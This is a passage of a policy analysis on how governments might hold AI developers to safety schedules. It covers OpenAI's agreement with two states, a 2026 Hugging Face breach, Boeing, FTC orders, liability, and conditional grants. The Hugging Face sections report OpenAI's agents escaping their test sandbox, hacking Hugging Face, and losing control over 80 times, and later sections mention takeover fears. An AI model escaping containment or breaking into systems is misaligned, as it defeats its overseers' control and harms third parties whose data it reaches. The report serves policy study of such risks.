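The Commission does not appear to have used this power on an AI developer yet. It has used the equivalent power in competition law against Microsoft, which promised in 2009 to show European Windows users a screen offering them a choice of browsers. A Windows update omitted the screen for about 14 months, and the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million in 2013. Microsoft called the omission a technical error. The Commission had been relying largely on Microsoft to report on its own compliance.

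### How two states gained leverage over OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in that state, where OpenAI is headquartered.

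OpenAI originally planned to end the nonprofit's control of its business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024 and worked with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. After pressure from both, OpenAI proposed a for-profit public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would still control.

OpenAI also had its own deadline, because SoftBank had agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion that could fall to $20 billion if the company had not restructured by the end of 2025. A lawsuit by either state could easily have run past that date, even if OpenAI eventually won. In September 2025, after the deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT, the two attorneys general told OpenAI's board that their offices would see safety "required and enforced", according to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025). OpenAI signed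 California's terms on 27 October, about nine weeks before the deadline.

### What OpenAI agreed to

The memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) has 28 numbered paragraphs. Delaware attached similar conditions to its statement that it did not object.

| Subject | What OpenAI must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Committee | Keep it under the nonprofit, with power to require safeguards or halt a release | Continuously |
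| Directors of the for-profit company | Consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits, on safety and security questions | Continuously |
| Separate boards | Have a second nonprofit director, besides the safety committee's chair, who does not sit on the company's board | Within one year |
| Meetings with California | Make senior company staff available, and separately the nonprofit's strategy committee | Every quarter for the staff; twice a year for the committee |
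| Notice to California | Warn the state before the nonprofit consents to a change of control or mission, a loss of its power to appoint the company's board, or a move out of California | At least 21 days before |
| Public reporting | Publish the company's progress towards its mission | At least once a year |

The safety committee has considerable formal power. It can stop a release even when the model's risk is below OpenAI's own thresholds, and a contract between the nonprofit and the company must give it an effective right to approve safety decisions. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he may attend all its meetings and must receive its safety information.

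The notice clause is well drafted. The 21 days start only when California has all the material facts, and the state can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. But to block a change of control, California would still have to go to court and rely on its powers under charity law. The clause also doesn't cover a cut in the safety committee's authority, which is the change that matters most for safety. Another paragraph requires "advance notice" of such a cut but doesn't specify how many days, so OpenAI could perhaps comply by giving notice the day before.

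The remedy is weaker than in any of the four instruments above. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, but the memorandum sets no penalties. It is also an agreement and not a court order, so OpenAI would risk contempt only if California sued, proved a breach and got an order that OpenAI then disobeyed. But neither side can end the agreement without the other's consent. Jennings told Delaware Public Media (2025) that she was "not shy" about suing if she had to.

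Only one term is a one-off milestone with a deadline, and it concerns a board seat. It was due in late October 2026, and anyone can check it by comparing the two boards' members. The safety terms mostly set out who may stop a release but don't specify when they must. KPBS (2025) reported that critics feared the for-profit company could still end up making the decisions. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 organisations asked Bonta to revisit the deal, citing evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

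### After the Hugging Face breach

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first serious test of these terms. California's SB 53 did not help much. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law's reporting duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running.

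The 2025 agreement did not clearly cover the breach either. The safety committee oversees development as well as release, so it could have demanded stronger containment for OpenAI's tests. But no term required it to, or set a standard for containing a model during a test.

The states therefore turned to their general powers. In August a coalition of states demanded that OpenAI stop the kind of testing that had led to the hack until it could show that it had such testing under control, but the letter could not compel OpenAI to comply. Alabama then opened an investigation under its consumer protection laws, according to Reuters' *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026). California served a subpoena at the end of September. Delaware had also served one by early November, a year after approving the restructuring, as Baker reported in *Delaware DOJ launches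 probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026).

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company assured the public it was testing its models under strict control, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had already escaped. OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesman said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court had ruled on the allegations when International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* described the case.

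The suit makes two claims, one under California's unfair competition law and one for public nuisance, and neither alleges breach of the 2025 agreement. Bonta could have brought both against any company that behaved the same way, which suggests that the agreement gave him little to enforce.

It doesn't seem to have given him much information either. OpenAI had promised to provide "timely information about its operations" around its quarterly meetings with his office, but the state complains that the company answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and published detailed reports. A clause requiring a written report within 72 hours of every loss of control would have left much less room for dispute.

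California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once against both the OpenAI nonprofit and the company, the penalties would total $400,000, which is negligible for OpenAI. But courts can count violations differently. In a case about surgical mesh, California won $302 million from Johnson & Johnson because the courts counted each misleading communication as a separate violation.

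The injunction probably matters more. It would force OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). A settlement could turn those demands into a court order with dates and stipulated penalties, which the 2025 agreement lacks. That order would bind only OpenAI, even though Anthropic and Meta have reported their own incidents. OpenAI's complaint about being singled out has some merit, because its rivals could keep testing while it rebuilt its systems.

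### Boeing's broken agreement

Boeing's case shows what can happen when a company breaks its agreement and the government must decide how to respond. Two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people, and prosecutors charged the company with conspiring to defraud the aviation regulator about the aircraft's flight-control software. In January 2021 Boeing signed a deferred prosecution agreement that required it to pay about $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines, and to strengthen its programme for preventing and detecting fraud. If it complied for three years, prosecutors would drop the charge. They did not require an independent monitor, so they relied on Boeing's own reports.

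On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. That May the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to put an adequate compliance programme in place. Boeing disagreed, but the agreement let the department decide whether there had been a breach.

Boeing then agreed to plead guilty and accept a monitor. In December 2024 Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal, partly because of the role it gave diversity policy in choosing the monitor. In May 2025, under the Trump administration, the Justice Department instead agreed not to prosecute in return for about $1.1 billion, including $455 million that Boeing would spend on its own compliance and safety. Boeing would hire a consultant instead of having a monitor. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, although he wrote that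 the deal did not secure the accountability that passengers' safety required.

The breach cost Boeing money, but the government took more than three years to find it, and the company avoided both a trial and a conviction. Boeing's central duty was to run an adequate compliance programme, with no intermediate steps that prosecutors could have checked in, say, 2022. Interim deadlines and a monitor might have exposed the problem sooner, but they would not have made prosecutors willing to go to trial.

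### Orders the FTC took back

In December 2024 the FTC finalised an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce detailed customer reviews from a few words of input. The order barred the company from selling any service that generates reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner in the minority, voted against it. A year later, with Ferguson as chairman, the agency set the order aside, citing President Trump's instruction to review past orders that burdened AI innovation. In July 2025 it had also set aside orders that kept two oil executives off the boards of Exxon Mobil and Chevron, about six months after finalising them.

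Ferguson had a respectable argument in the Rytr case, since the tool had lawful uses and the FTC had not shown that customers posted the false reviews. An agency should be able to withdraw an order it thinks is wrong. But a developer that signs a 20-year safety order with the FTC can reasonably hope that friendlier commissioners will end it much sooner. A consent decree is harder to drop because a judge has to agree, and a settlement with a state doesn't depend on who controls the federal government.

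### What the FTC's inquiry could lead to

The FTC's investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers could end with no action, a complaint or consent orders. Consent orders would be the most useful result for anyone who wants a compliance schedule, because they could set deadlines with penalties for missing them.

To obtain an order or settlement, the FTC needs a plausible violation. It can allege deception if a company misdescribed its safeguards. It can also allege unfairness if a practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. A break-in by a developer's agents at a company holding other people's data fits the unfairness test fairly well, and the FTC has brought many data-security cases. The risk that a model might help somebody make a biological weapon fits it badly, because the FTC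 would have to show that the injury was likely.

The FTC can't use a settlement with one developer to bind the rest, and it has no power to license models. It could negotiate the same dates with several developers at once, which would come close to an industry-wide rule. A developer that refused to sign wouldn't be bound by the dates until the FTC won a case against it, which could take years.

### Finding something to bargain over

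The main limit on individual orders is that officials need either a violation or a request for approval before they can negotiate an order. OpenAI's history as a charity gave two states a say in its restructuring, and an investor's deadline made delay by those states expensive for the company. Google and Meta have never been charities, so no attorney general can use that route against them. Other approvals are a poor substitute. For example, a competition authority can attach conditions to a merger, but those conditions must address harm to competition, which a deadline for testing a model's knowledge of biology would not do.

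A state can also use an approval as leverage only once. After OpenAI restructured, the states could no longer threaten to hold up the deal, and California had to wait for another reason to act. The Hugging Face hack provided one with fairly little harm to the public, but waiting for a violation would be a terrible way to handle the risk of an engineered epidemic.

A company can break the law without hurting anyone, for example by publishing its safety framework late or missing New York's 72-hour reporting limit. An attorney general could use that small violation to negotiate an order with stricter deadlines. Individual orders would therefore work better alongside a statute with simple, frequent deadlines, because officials could negotiate over a missed deadline before anyone was harmed.

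## Sixth view: fixed schedules are the wrong tool

Supporters of the other five views disagree about who should set the dates and what should happen to a company that misses them, but they all accept that milestones would help. Some critics reject that premise. Conservatives who favor light regulation and some legal scholars think fixed duties slow American companies down and soon go out of date. Supporters of liability would make developers pay for the harm they cause and let them choose their own precautions. Advocates of a halt think a schedule permits frontier AI development that governments should stop.

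### Slower companies and protected incumbents

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, attacked broad AI regulation in a summer 2024 speech. He said AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their products, place former employees in government to write the rules, and then applaud the result. According to the committee's *Sen. Cruz*, he warned that Congress would have "protected large, powerful, incumbent companies from competition" while driving innovation to China.

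President Trump also worries about China. When he cancelled the signing of an AI order in May 2026, he told reporters he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). The version he signed in June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), attributes American leadership partly to the refusal to impose "overly burdensome regulation". It also rules out any new licensing requirement for AI models, according to Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*.

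The full argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Fixed duties cost American developers time and money that Chinese developers don't have to spend.
2. Large companies can bear these costs more easily than small ones.
3. AI changes faster than legislators can rewrite the duties.
4. Fixed duties therefore leave the United States with fewer and slower developers, who follow rules written for older models.

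The claim about large companies is the weakest, because a legislature can exempt small ones. The FRONTIER Act's framework and audit duties, for instance, would not apply to companies below its revenue and spending thresholds. The trade group NetChoice told the Washington Examiner that the draft published in June could put entrepreneurs' trade secrets at risk, but the draft's duties for large developers began at $500 million in revenue.

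Cruz and Trump also make opposite predictions about how regulation would affect leading AI companies. Cruz thinks the companies ask for regulation because it protects them, whereas Trump wrote in September that strong regulation would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Anthropic's decision to circulate its own bill fits Cruz's suspicion better, although that bill would mainly bind Anthropic and its largest rivals.

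How much a schedule slows a developer depends on the milestone. Hiring an auditor by 31 December need not delay a model at all, while a 30-day review before release could delay every model by a month. Chinese developers also have to register public services with their government, though mostly because of what the models might output. Nobody knows how much delay the United States can accept without losing its lead. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) treats the size of that lead as one of several uncertainties.

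Neither Cruz nor the administration objects to every deadline. *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (Kraus, 2026) credits Cruz with the only major AI bill that Congress has passed since ChatGPT appeared, the Take It Down Act. It gave online platforms a year to set up a process for removing intimate images posted without consent, and it requires them to act on a valid request within 48 hours. The administration has since agreed on dates with six developers. In 2024 Cruz objected to broad duties aimed at dangers he called "theoretical". That objection is harder to make about hacking now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, and Cruz is himself negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models.

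Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute expects the threat of a veto to help advocates of light-touch regulation. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), he sees an opening for modest rules that both the Democratic majorities and Trump could accept.

### Duties that go out of date

The objection about ageing rules is harder to answer. Most frontier AI laws determine whom they cover by how much computing power was used to train a model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that this used to work well because developers improved their models mainly by using more chips and energy, so a regulator could track those resources and roughly predict what the next model would be able to do.

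OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, weakened that link. OpenAI trained it to reason before answering, and it performs better on many tasks when it has more time to think. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A threshold can also cover too many companies, because as computing gets cheaper, models that are no longer near the frontier eventually cross it.

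Counting the operations is also hard. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computing a developer uses to generate synthetic training data, or a failed run that it has to restart. A developer near the threshold would prefer the method that kept it below, and two states with the same legal threshold could cover different models if they counted differently.

Supporters of schedules can propose letting officials update the threshold. The European Commission can do this under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, whereas California's SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment, according to the Center for Data Innovation. The Center wants CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, to develop a definition based on capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a law which applied only to models with dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.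 A legislature could avoid this by covering companies by size, setting test dates, and using capability triggers only to decide which safeguards each company needs.

A sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it, would force Congress to reconsider old milestones. But a developer behind schedule might wait for the law to expire. Congress may also fail to renew a law that most of its members support. A 2015 law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025.

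Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let developers ask federal agencies to change or waive rules that impede their work. Waiving a milestone would in effect extend its deadline. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, Congress would receive regular reports on how often agencies granted waivers.

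### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base most duties on a company's characteristics, as US banking and insurance law often does. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent over $1 billion on research and development for general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one.

| | Schedule for each model | Schedule for the company |
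|---|---|---|
| What brings a developer under the law | Training a model with more than a set amount of computing | Spending more than a set amount on AI in a year |
| When it must report | When it releases a new model | At regular intervals, and when it takes a decision that could greatly increase capability or risk |
| What the report covers | That model | Every model it is training, storing or using, and potentially its security and governance |
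| A likely dispute | Whether an updated model is "new" | Whether a decision was important enough to report |
| What it may miss | Small models working together; theft of research secrets | Dangerous models from smaller companies |

A developer that updates its model every two weeks could argue that no single update created a new model, and publish nothing for a year. If it owed a quarterly report on all its models, anyone could check on 1 April whether the first report had arrived. The report could also cover internal tests, like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

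But it becomes harder to use an access gate to punish a missed milestone. Suspending a whole company over poor staff vetting could cut customers off from all its models, so a regulator might never do it. A large fine, or a ban on starting the next training run, would be a more credible threat. Extensions would also matter more, because postponing one report could delay scrutiny of everything the company does.

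The FRONTIER Act's three tiers already mix the two approaches. A company might try to escape a spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries, but regulators already deal with this in banking, and there are few enough frontier developers that regulators would probably notice. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread to smaller companies.

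The White House task force may let the industry create a self-regulatory organisation, which would also regulate whole companies. In a design described by Lawfare, every frontier developer would have to follow the organisation's rules but could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. The closest model is FINRA, the private body that polices US stockbrokers. The Cato Institute points out that a federal appeals court thought FINRA probably couldn't use a fast-track procedure to expel a member before the government had reviewed the case. An AI version would probably also have to wait for government review before using its heaviest penalty.

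The Cato Institute prefers several specialised private evaluators, each under an existing agency, and wants regulation to move "at the speed of their release cycles". It still recommends fixed deadlines for the agencies' reviews and a limited time for developers to fix minor problems. Those are milestones, so its objection is mainly about who sets them and how easily they can change.

### Liability and insurance

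Liability leaves the precautions to the developer and makes it pay if they fail. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a bill that would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' operators and developers, and Lori Trahan has proposed another, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Trahan also sponsors the FRONTIER Act, so she evidently wants both liability and a schedule. Those who would rely on liability instead argue that:

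1. A developer knows more about its own models than a regulator does.
2. If it has to pay for all the harm it causes, it will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.
3. Courts can make it pay.
4. The government should therefore charge developers for harm and let them choose their own precautions.

This works reasonably well for a break-in at one company, where the victim can estimate its losses and knows whom to sue. For a catastrophe, the weakest premise is that courts can make the developer pay. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing an epidemic that does $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but a developer worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, so its expected bill is only $1 billion. A $3 billion safeguard that removed the risk would leave society $7 billion better off on average, but the developer would save $2 billion on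 average by not using it.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed closing this gap with punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. If the same carelessness also had a 1-in-10 chance of causing a $100 million accident, a court would have to add $90 billion in punitive damages, 900 times the victims' losses, to make up the missing $9 billion. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten times the compensation or more will seldom be constitutional.

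Compulsory insurance has the advantage of charging the developer before anything goes wrong. An insurer can inspect the company and raise the premium if it finds weak safeguards. But no insurer could pay $10 trillion either. US nuclear law deals with a smaller version of this problem. Reactor operators must carry $500 million of private insurance for each site, and if an accident causes more damage than that, all of them pay into a shared pool, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law limits what operators owe beyond that. Insured operators still need licences and must accept government inspections.

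Insurance might also bring schedules back. An insurer could tell a developer to fix a weakness within 60 days or lose its cover. If the law banned developers from operating without cover, the insurer's deadline would work as an access gate, and the public might never see its terms.

Dean Ball, one of the two writers on company-level regulation, has separately proposed rewarding developers with protection from lawsuits. *Liability for Misuse of Models* describes his plan, in which the government would license competing private standard-setters, and a developer that met their standards would be protected from claims over customers' misuse. Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, broadly agrees but thinks the approach depends on developers facing market incentives. A model used only internally has no customers to put pressure on its developer.

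Victims of smaller accidents would also benefit from a schedule. In many US states, breaking a safety law can help prove negligence, so a missed milestone could make it easier for victims to win lawsuits.

### Stopping development altogether

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for an international ban on developing superintelligence. A public statement that year, signed by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among others, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Supporters of a ban in Congress include the sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan. Crowell & Moring report that El-Sayed wants to ban both superintelligence and AI systems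 that design more capable successors.

Their argument has four steps:

1. A system far more capable than people could escape human control and kill everyone.
2. Nobody knows how to make such a system safe, or how to tell beforehand which model will be the first.
3. A schedule lets developers continue once they meet its milestones, even if those milestones don't prove that the next model is safe.
4. Governments should therefore stop development until somebody can show that it is safe.

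The White House Accord and the state laws fit the third step, because a developer can meet their deadlines without making its next model any safer. A safety framework due in March 2028 would also arrive too late if Dario Amodei is right. In September 2026 he feared that a group of AI agents could take over "the entire internet" within six to twelve months, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

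The argument's weakest premise, which it leaves unstated, is that a halt would hold. The US government could stop American frontier developers but not those in China, so a US-only halt might just change who builds the system first. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban. Such a ban would need inspectors who knew who had large numbers of chips and what they were training with them. Registration and audits under a schedule could provide some of that information and train some of those inspectors. Advocates of a halt can fairly answer that companies would cite every audit they passed as a reason to continue.

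A schedule can also include a power to halt work on a model. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a developer's work on a model, including its internal use, if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the technical means to shut their systems down. Neither bill would help much if the first sign of danger came after the model had escaped control. A capability trigger set well below the dangerous level would leave more room for error, but somebody would still have to choose that level without knowing where the danger starts.

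Several calls for a halt work like access gates, because each sets a condition for ending the halt. The 2025 statement makes scientific consensus a condition, though people could easily disagree about whether it had been reached. The Sanders-Casar bill would pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, and Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would ban self-improving models until the government has put safeguards in place. Under both bills, the government has to meet the milestone, and a company can do little except lobby for it. Developers would have a strong reason to want the agency set up quickly, but much less reason to want it to be strict.

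## Are companies easier to hold to a schedule than public bodies?

Governments have far more experience holding states, cities and school districts to staged duties than holding AI companies to them. US officials have set dates for desegregating schools, cleaning up the air and redesigning driving licences. These cases are useful evidence for AI only where the same enforcement methods work on companies, and some don't. The federal government once threatened school districts with the loss of about a sixth of their spending, but it has nothing comparable to take away from Google. However, a regulator can suspend a company's licence, while it can't close a state.

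| Lever | Against a state, city or school district | Against a company | Usually stronger against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines | Taxpayers pay | Shareholders pay, though a jury may have to decide first | Companies |
| Withheld money | Often a large part of the budget, but courts limit the conditions | Usually a tiny part of a frontier developer's income | Public bodies |
| Loss of permission to operate | Not available | Available if a law requires permission | Companies |
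| Contempt of court | Judges must go carefully with elected officials | Judges can also punish executives | Companies |
| Takeover by a receiver | Courts and states have done it to prisons and schools | Common with failed banks, untried with AI developers | Public bodies |
| Insolvency | States can't go bankrupt; cities sometimes can, but they carry on | The company may close or sell its models | Public bodies, which outlast it |
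| Relocation | Impossible | Possible, at a cost | Public bodies, which can't leave |
| Who bears the harm | Residents, pupils and drivers | Shareholders first, then staff and customers | Companies |

### Limits on conditional grants

The federal government often attaches conditions to grants because the rule against commandeering bars Congress from requiring a state to pass a law or run a federal programme. One of the main cases on this rule, *New York v. United States* (1992), concerned a staged schedule. A 1985 law gave states a series of deadlines, running to 1996, to arrange disposal of their low-level radioactive waste. States that met the deadlines received a share of the surcharges on waste. Those that fell behind faced higher surcharges, and eventually other states could refuse their waste. A state that still had no arrangement by 1996 would have to take ownership of the waste or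 pay for the resulting harm.

The Supreme Court upheld the payments and the refusals but struck down the last penalty because it amounted to an order to the state. Congress could give a company such an order without raising this problem. For example, it could require every frontier developer to secure its model weights by 1 June without offering anything in return.

Grants have limits of their own. In *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981), the Court held that Congress must state a condition unambiguously, so that a state knows what it is agreeing to. *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) upheld a law that withheld 5% of highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. McGrail (2026), in *The AI Preemption Executive Order’s BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles*, lists the five tests that came out of that case. A condition must:

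1. serve the general welfare;
2. give clear notice;
3. relate to the purpose of the grant;
4. not require anything that the Constitution forbids;
5. not be so heavy that pressure becomes compulsion.

In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a funding condition that put less than half of 1% of the state's budget at risk. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), states that refused to expand Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, risked losing all their Medicaid money, which was over 10% of an average state's budget. The Court called that coercion and let states refuse the expansion without losing their existing Medicaid money. The point at which a funding threat becomes coercive must lie somewhere between those two figures, but the Court has never said where.

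Companies have no such protection against conditions attached to large offers. If a small AI firm earned 90% of its revenue from the Pentagon, the Pentagon could still make the next contract depend on a security audit.

### Paying Southern schools to desegregate

The best evidence that withholding money can change a public body's behavior comes from the American South in the 1960s. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 barred federal money for school districts that discriminated, and a 1965 law created large grants, known as Title I, for districts with many poor children. To receive the money, a district needed either a court-ordered desegregation plan or its own plan that met federal guidelines.

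The 1965 guidelines were vague, but the 1966 version was closer to a schedule, with targets based on the share of pupils moved the previous year. If a district had moved 8 or 9% of its black pupils into formerly white schools, officials expected it to double that share. They expected a district at 4 or 5% to triple it.

Cascio, Gordon and colleagues (2009), in *Paying for Progress*, measured the effect in 916 districts across ten states. Comparing large grants with small ones would have been misleading, because the poorest districts got the most money and also tended to desegregate less. The economists instead used differences between states. The grant formula multiplied a district's number of poor children by a figure based on its state's past school spending, so two equally poor districts in different states could have very different amounts at stake. The economists checked whether poor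 districts desegregated more, relative to rich ones, in the states where the extra money was larger. They calculated each grant from enrolment before the programme began, because white families leaving in response to desegregation could have changed the amount per pupil.

They found that each additional $100 per pupil (in 2007 dollars) made a district 8.4 percentage points less likely to stop at token desegregation, which they defined as having less than 2% of black pupils in schools with any white pupils. The average grant was $277 per pupil, or about 17% of districts' previous spending. They estimated that the conditions on the grants explain about 36% of the move away from token desegregation between 1964 and 1966. An average district would have required $1,200 per pupil to make that move, so the grants were too small to overcome most of the resistance.

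The districts that responded to the money also did very little beyond what was required. They moved from under 2% to between 2 and 6%, and the size of the grant had no detectable effect on whether they went above 6%. Court orders later achieved much more. The grants did spare the courts some work, since each additional $100 in 1966 grant money still made a district 10 points less likely to be under a court order in 1970. By 1972 that effect had roughly halved and was no longer statistically significant.

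Officials did carry out the threat, and by 1966 they had deferred or ended payments to more than 20% of districts. But enforcement was patchy. In South Carolina, where Cascio and colleagues had figures for both years, only about 28% of districts that seemed to have missed their targets had payments deferred, while every district that met its target was paid on time. In Alabama, Governor George Wallace offered state money to districts that defied the rules. From 1969 the Nixon administration stopped withholding funds.

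A frontier developer has much less reason than a poor school district to change its behaviour for public money, since even the Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth less than 1% of the company's sales. But the study suggests that a developer which wants the money will meet the milestone as written and probably do no more, so the milestone should require what the government actually wants.

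### Highway money and driving licences

The Clean Air Act sets out staged sanctions that officials almost never carry out in full. If a state fails to submit an adequate plan for cleaning up its air, the Environmental Protection Agency can make a formal finding, which starts the countdown to sanctions. After 18 months, new factories in the area must offset each tonne of pollution with two tonnes of cuts elsewhere. After 24 months, the federal government stops approving most highway projects there, though safety projects can continue.

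The agency has started the clock many times but has hardly ever withheld highway money. In September 2019, for example, it threatened California over a backlog of more than 100 plans, and California kept its highway money. Sanctions may be rare because the threat works, since a state can stop the clock by fixing its plan, or because the agency accepts weak plans to avoid a fight over highway money. Both explanations are probably true in different states.

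Under a related rule, a city region can't get federal money for most new roads unless its transport plan is consistent with its air-quality plan. The rule applies automatically, so no official had to decide to punish Atlanta when its plan failed the test in 1998. The failure held up many road projects, and in 1999 Georgia created a regional transport authority to deal with the problem.

The REAL ID Act of 2005, which set federal standards for driving licences, is a much worse example. Congress couldn't order states to issue the new licences, so it barred federal agencies, including airport security, from accepting the old ones from May 2008. Many states objected to the cost or the loss of privacy, and some forbade their officials to comply. The Department of Homeland Security gave them more time. When Montana wrote in 2008 refusing to ask for an extension, the department treated the letter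 as a request and granted one.

The department kept postponing the date, citing the pandemic for some of the later delays. Airports began enforcing the rule on 7 May 2025, almost exactly 17 years late. Even then, staff let many passengers with old licences through after extra checks, and since February 2026 those passengers have been able to pay $45 for an identity check.

If officials had enforced the sanction in 2008, they would have turned away travellers from whole states at the airport, even though those travellers had no say in their state's decision. A $45 charge is mild enough for officials to impose. Regulators would face a similar choice with an AI model that hospitals rely on, and a restriction on new customers might be more believable than a threat to switch the model off.

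### Broadband money and state AI laws

In December 2025 the Trump administration used a conditional grant to discourage states from regulating AI. The money came from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund for connecting homes to the internet, which had about $21 billion left after states planned their construction projects. President Trump signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the part of the money meant for uses other than construction. A second provision in the order targets other federal grants, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

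Commerce had until 11 March 2026 to list the onerous laws and publish the funding rules, but had done neither by 24 April (Axios' *AI+ Government*, 2026). At a Senate hearing that week, Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether the standard was basically not to legislate on AI at all. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick replied that everyone should work together on best practices, and said he expected a plan within two months (Broadband Breakfast's *Lutnick Aiming for Non-Deployment Guidance ‘Over the Next Two Months’*, 2026). In September NTIA, the agency in charge, opened a new round of construction grants but left other uses for later guidance (Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants*, 2026). Senators from both parties were still asking for that guidance at the end of the month (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

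The threat affected state legislation without any rules in place. In Louisiana, legislators withdrew or stopped work on four AI bills after hearing that the White House opposed them. One of the legislators, Senator Jay Luneau, said the state stood to lose a lot of money that would help many people (Broadband Breakfast, *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding*, 2026). In Missouri, where about $900 million was at stake, an AI bill stalled after lawmakers raised the same worry (Route Fifty, *Missouri AI regulations stall as lawmakers fear loss of rural broadband funds*, 2026). Virginia's Democrats shelved or killed more than a dozen AI bills, partly for the same reason, according to Pluribus News.

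It is hard to say how many of those bills would have passed anyway. Louisiana dropped only some of its AI proposals. Colorado replaced its AI law, which the order had singled out, with a narrower one, but its governor had already expressed reservations about the original when he signed it in 2024, as National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) notes. The order also did not stop the laws that matter most for frontier developers. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump signed the order, and California's SB 53 took effect on schedule.

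McGrail thinks the condition would probably lose in court if judges reached the question. He works for an AI-safety advocacy group, but he argues carefully and concedes a good deal to the administration. A claim of coercion would probably fail because the money at stake is at most 2 to 3% of a state's annual spending. The problem is that states lacked notice. The broadband statute never mentions AI, so a state couldn't have known in 2021 that accepting the program might affect its AI laws.

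Congress had a chance to give that notice. In June 2025, Senator Ted Cruz released a budget text that tied broadband money to a ten-year ban on state AI laws, according to *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old* (2025), a Democratic press release from the Senate Commerce Committee. The Senate removed the ban.

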